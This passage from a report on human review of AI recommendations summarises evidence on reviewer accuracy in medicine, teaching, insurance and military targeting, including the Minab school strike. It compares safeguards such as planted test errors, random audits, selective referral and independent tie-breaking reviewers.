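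The British readers, the physicians in Pakistan and the heart-sound participants had both but still followed many wrong recommendations. This may be because their evidence was the same image, text or recording that the AI had judged, whereas Allegheny's staff knew things from the call and the county's records that the score left out. Two cases don't fit this explanation. The Swedish radiologists did well even though they mostly looked at the same images as their AI, and the care-management doctors added almost nothing to an algorithm based on insurance claims, even though they knew their patients far better than it did.

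Review time per case matches the results even less closely. The Swedish radiologists probably spent about a minute on each scan, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Nobody can review a claim in 1.2 seconds, but above some minimum time, other conditions seem to matter more.

The ten cases differ in country, profession, stakes and difficulty, so several explanations fit equally well and the cases cannot prove what caused their outcomes. They also measure performance differently, so the Swedish readers might have done no better than the British ones on the cancers that the AI missed. To isolate a cause, an organisation would have to vary one condition at random, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of its reviewers twice as long for each review.

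### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's 26 October run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI alone.

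The table reports each difference as a number of standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

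On average, people did better with AI than without it, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger, would have produced even better results.

The averages combine opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same screen and an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. People correctly classified 81% of bird photographs alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

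The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), but not when they created something such as a text or an image (+0.19, not distinguishable from zero). Nearly every reviewer in the table above chose among fixed options.

In the newer studies, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis found no such effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. They also found signs that small studies report larger gains, so the +0.53 estimate may be too high.

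The pooled results may understate how well reviewers perform when they learn on the job. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence that humans and AI performed better together in studies that gave this feedback.

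Health care seems broadly similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians generally improved with AI but beat both baselines less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other. This is another reason to be cautious about making doctors judge first, which did not help in the heart sounds case.

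### The same mistake with a different label

Reviewers may also treat a mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark.

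| Mark under review | Average distance from the fair mark, labelled as a colleague's | Average distance, labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, harsh marks with the AI label ended up 0.30 points further from the fair mark (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%. The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. However, the researchers asked about competence only after the marking, so the teachers may have answered partly to justify what they had already done.

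The wrong mark itself mattered more than the label. The mark was three points off, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague still removed only about half of that error, even with the answer list in front of them.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers would be most likely to let errors stand when a system treats people too strictly, since a refused claim or a low funding level resembles a harsh mark. But the effect of the label may depend on the profession. The radiologists in Strasbourg corrected an AI more often than a colleague, after reading a summary of the AI's common failures. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology appeared to defer most to harsh AI marks, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the team is developing a training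 programme. Megalokonomou says it has to show teachers how their own judgement is likely to go wrong, because telling them that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

### Speed and the strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting can require much faster decisions than a hospital does. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, during the US and Israeli war on Iran.

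A targeting decision needs far more checking than a mammogram, which a Swedish radiologist reads in about 72 seconds. But 86 seconds per target was the pace of the whole operation, while the 72 seconds and Cigna's 1.2 seconds are each one person's pace. If 50 teams had checked targets in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Nobody can say whether the pace left room for review without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how many targets they had vetted before the war.

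On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that traces the strike to outdated data, satellite images and the use of Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI from the same investigation. Its headline overstates its text, which lists AI as one of several contributing failures. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

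The Pentagon has not settled the dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says an investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the results published. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Accounts of the investigation's conclusions therefore come from officials who spoke to the press.

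The reported causes also need different remedies. If the analysts had too little time, a larger team might have caught the error. If the database wrongly listed the school as a military building, an unhurried analyst who checked the target against it would have approved the target too. Only newer evidence, such as a recent photograph, could have exposed that mistake.

### Reviewers who lose their skills

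A reviewer can catch an AI's mistakes only while they can still do the work themselves, and using AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

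The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in patients or season may have contributed to the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

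| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they were no better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Loss of skill remains plausible, but nobody has shown that it is common. A hospital could check for it by having its doctors do some procedures without the AI and tracking their results, which would also give them practice.

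### Reviewers who are weaker than the model

The system may outperform even reviewers who keep all their skills. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a tool in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the tool correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

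The comparison favors the tool. 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams, not one generalist, would normally handle such hard cases. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Even so, the gap of 47 percentage points is too large to ignore. Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to study the tool with real patients.

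A physician who is right 36% of the time cannot usefully review this tool by substituting their own diagnosis whenever the two disagree. The tool is wrong in 17% of the difficult cases. Even if the physician corrected a third of those errors, review would do more harm than good if they also overrode more than about 7% of the tool's correct diagnoses.

Such a physician can still make checks that do not require a better diagnosis than the software's, such as noticing that it has the wrong patient's blood results or that the patient refuses the treatment. Confirming an answer can also be easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to order the test that confirms it or rules it out.

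### Planted test cases

Changes to the order of judgement, to explanations and to incentives are all meant to make reviewers think harder. Planting known errors is mainly a way to check whether they do. Airports do this in baggage screening, where it is called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and displays a message if the screener misses it. The airport learns how often its screeners catch threats, and the screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

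Suppose a hospital inserts 200 wrong recommendations among the 10,000 that its doctors review in a month, and they catch 120. The catch rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.068

so the true rate probably lies between 53% and 67%. This is precise enough to judge the department but not its individual doctors. If ten doctors each saw 20 of the planted errors and one caught 12, the same calculation would put that doctor's rate anywhere from about 39% to 81%.

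The hospital also has to know how often its doctors reject good advice, so its test should include recommendations it knows are right. If doctors wrongly overrode six of 200, or 3%, review would reduce errors whenever the software was wrong in more than about 5% of cases. Because six is a small number, the true rate of wrong overrides could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.4%, which would put that 5% threshold anywhere between 1% and 8%. The hospital would therefore gain more from adding correct recommendations to the test than from adding planted errors.

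Planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the catch rate will look too good. The hospital must also make sure no planted prescription can reach a patient. It can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Likewise, Allegheny County could not have tested its staff on the fault in its database before anyone knew about it.

The experiments by Dratsch and Qazi show that planted errors can be used to measure how often doctors catch mistakes. They did not test whether planting errors regularly makes doctors catch more. There is some indirect evidence that it does, since people may work better with AI when they learn how their decisions turned out, and the message after a missed error tells them this.

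### Random audit

An audit can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant as a test. The organisation picks finished cases at random, including those where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and an expert decides each one again without seeing the original answer. Federal inspectors did something similar when they sampled denials by private Medicare plans.

Audits need many cases when errors are rare. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 audited cases will contain about 50 wrong recommendations. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the catch rate would again be 60%, but with a range of 46% to 74%. The hospital would have to audit about 4,000 cases to match the precision of a test with 200 planted errors.

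A small audit can be falsely reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues audited their own AI agents by checking 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. Even if an audit of 30 cases found no mistakes, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. They also had an AI from a different family of models check larger samples, but warn that different models may make similar errors.

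### Sending people only the uncertain cases

People could also review fewer cases. In selective referral, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Swedish breast screening used a milder version, in which a radiologist still read every scan.

An experiment with radiologists supports dividing the work this way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, even though both may have been based on the same X-ray. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either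 a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, has proposed such a system. As *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes it, the AI would read the cases in which it was confident. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Rajpurkar cited a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its uncertain advice made their work worse.

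The reviewer from the first worked example illustrates how much the results of review depend on the AI's confidence. This reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of sound recommendations. The software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and refers 200 of the 1,000 to the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| Review of every case | 58.5 |
| Review of 200 referred cases that contain 42 of the errors | 38 |
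| Review of 200 referred cases that contain 10 of the errors | 52 |

When the cases that the software flags as uncertain are the ones it is more likely to get wrong, the same reviewer removes errors instead of adding them, and does a fifth of the work. Referring cases to the reviewer is slightly worse than no review if the software picks them no better than chance.

Under selective referral, nobody reviews the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong. The care-management algorithm would have passed this confidence test easily, because it predicted costs well and nothing would have marked its predictions as uncertain. An organisation that uses selective referral therefore also needs to audit the cases it does not refer.

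### A second, independent reviewer

An organisation can ask two people to judge the case instead of asking one person to judge the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. They combined answers people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

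It did not win by catching more of the AI's errors. The table covers cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person who received the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already made up their minds tended to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they endorsed far more of the AI's good advice. They also endorsed more of its bad advice, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. Using tie-breakers still gave better results overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

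A hospital that mainly wants protection from the AI's errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice. Based on the study's averages, independent tie-breaking does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The benefit also depends heavily on the second judge's skill. Berger and colleagues found that people with weak skills gained 17 percentage points over ordinary AI advice when the second judge was a strong performer, but lost about one point when the second judge was a weak one. They suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. The figures come from recombining old answers, so a hospital would still have to find out whether senior doctors had time to review a quarter or more of its cases, and whether they would judge as independently if they knew that every case they saw was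 disputed.
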